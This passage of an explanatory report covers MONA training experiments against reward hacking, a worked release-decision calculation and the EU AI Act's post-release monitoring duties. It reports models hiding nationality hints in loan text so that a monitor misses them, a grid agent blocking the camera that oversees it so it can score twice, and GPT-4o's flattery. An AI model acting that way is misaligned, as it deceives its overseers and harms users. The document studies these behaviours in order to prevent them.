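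In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

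The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block its view and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published training records. The agent blocked the camera to score twice 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

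These results depended on approval that didn't use outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers also based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten text. The hints about nationality returned, because they influenced the copy too. In the grid, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath's pilot was also small, consisting mostly of single runs with at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with around a million in the original.

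MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Letting the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one recovers some performance, but in the grid experiment it also made cheating more likely. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and patch most reward hacking. That advice needs to be reconsidered as agents get better at hiding reward hacking.

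MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, because a flattering reply earns its high rating immediately and MONA removes only the incentive to set up rewards in later steps. It could help against an assistant that learns to make users dependent over many chats, provided the overseer doesn't approve of the individual replies that encourage dependence.

### One release decision in numbers

The assistant's makers have a new version that will certainly bring users 1 unit of benefit a month. There is also a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would do users 4 units of harm a month and which the three-month calls would reveal. The makers are planning for one year and have three policies to choose from. They can release the version and keep it, release it and withdraw it after three months if the calls reveal the fault, or run a small trial for three months and release it only if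 no fault appears.

The result depends on whether withdrawal ends the loss. If the assistant gives users bad reminders, it does. If it has persuaded them to sell a house or break with a friend, the loss may last for the rest of the year whatever the makers do. Assuming for now that the calls always reveal a fault and that the trial is too small to affect the totals, the expected net benefits are:

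| Policy | Withdrawal ends the loss | The loss continues |
|---|---|---|
| Release and keep | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Release, withdraw if faulty | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Trial first, release if sound | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Keeping the version gains 12 units but has a 0.2 chance of losing 48, so its expected value is 12 − 0.2 × 48 = 2.4 units. Waiting for the trial gives up three months of benefit but avoids the fault, so its expected value is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the harm is reversible, releasing the version and watching it is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (3 − 12) = 7.8, which is 0.6 more than waiting. If the harm is irreversible, withdrawing the version removes its benefit without undoing the harm, so the best alternative to waiting is to keep it, and waiting is worth 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.8 units more.

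If the makers compared only the certain gain with the expected loss, they would approve the release in both cases, because the difference, 2.4, is positive. They would overlook the option of deciding later with better information, which an irreversible release removes. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about environmental damage in 1974. In this example, waiting is better when the chance of a fault exceeds 25% if the harm is reversible, or about 8% if it is irreversible.

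Waiting is worthwhile only if the trial can detect the fault. If it detects a fault 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound version 5% of the time, waiting in the irreversible case is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 9 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 27, or about 4.7 units, where 27 is the net loss from nine months with the fault. If the trial measures only ratings and rejects sound and faulty versions alike 5% of the time, the value drops to 1.7, which is worse than releasing immediately. A larger trial improves detection but exposes more people. With a tenth of all users in the trial, waiting would be worth only about 6.5 units even if the trial always detected the fault.

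The makers will have to guess the chance of a fault, so they should check whether the decision changes across the range of plausible guesses. They also shouldn't rely on the total alone when a few people would bear a severe loss. A minute saved for each of a million users doesn't obviously make up for somebody losing their home, even if the total is positive.

### Who must monitor after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act.

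An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because some users ask it about a lease, so Article 72 may never require its makers to find out how those users are doing three months later.
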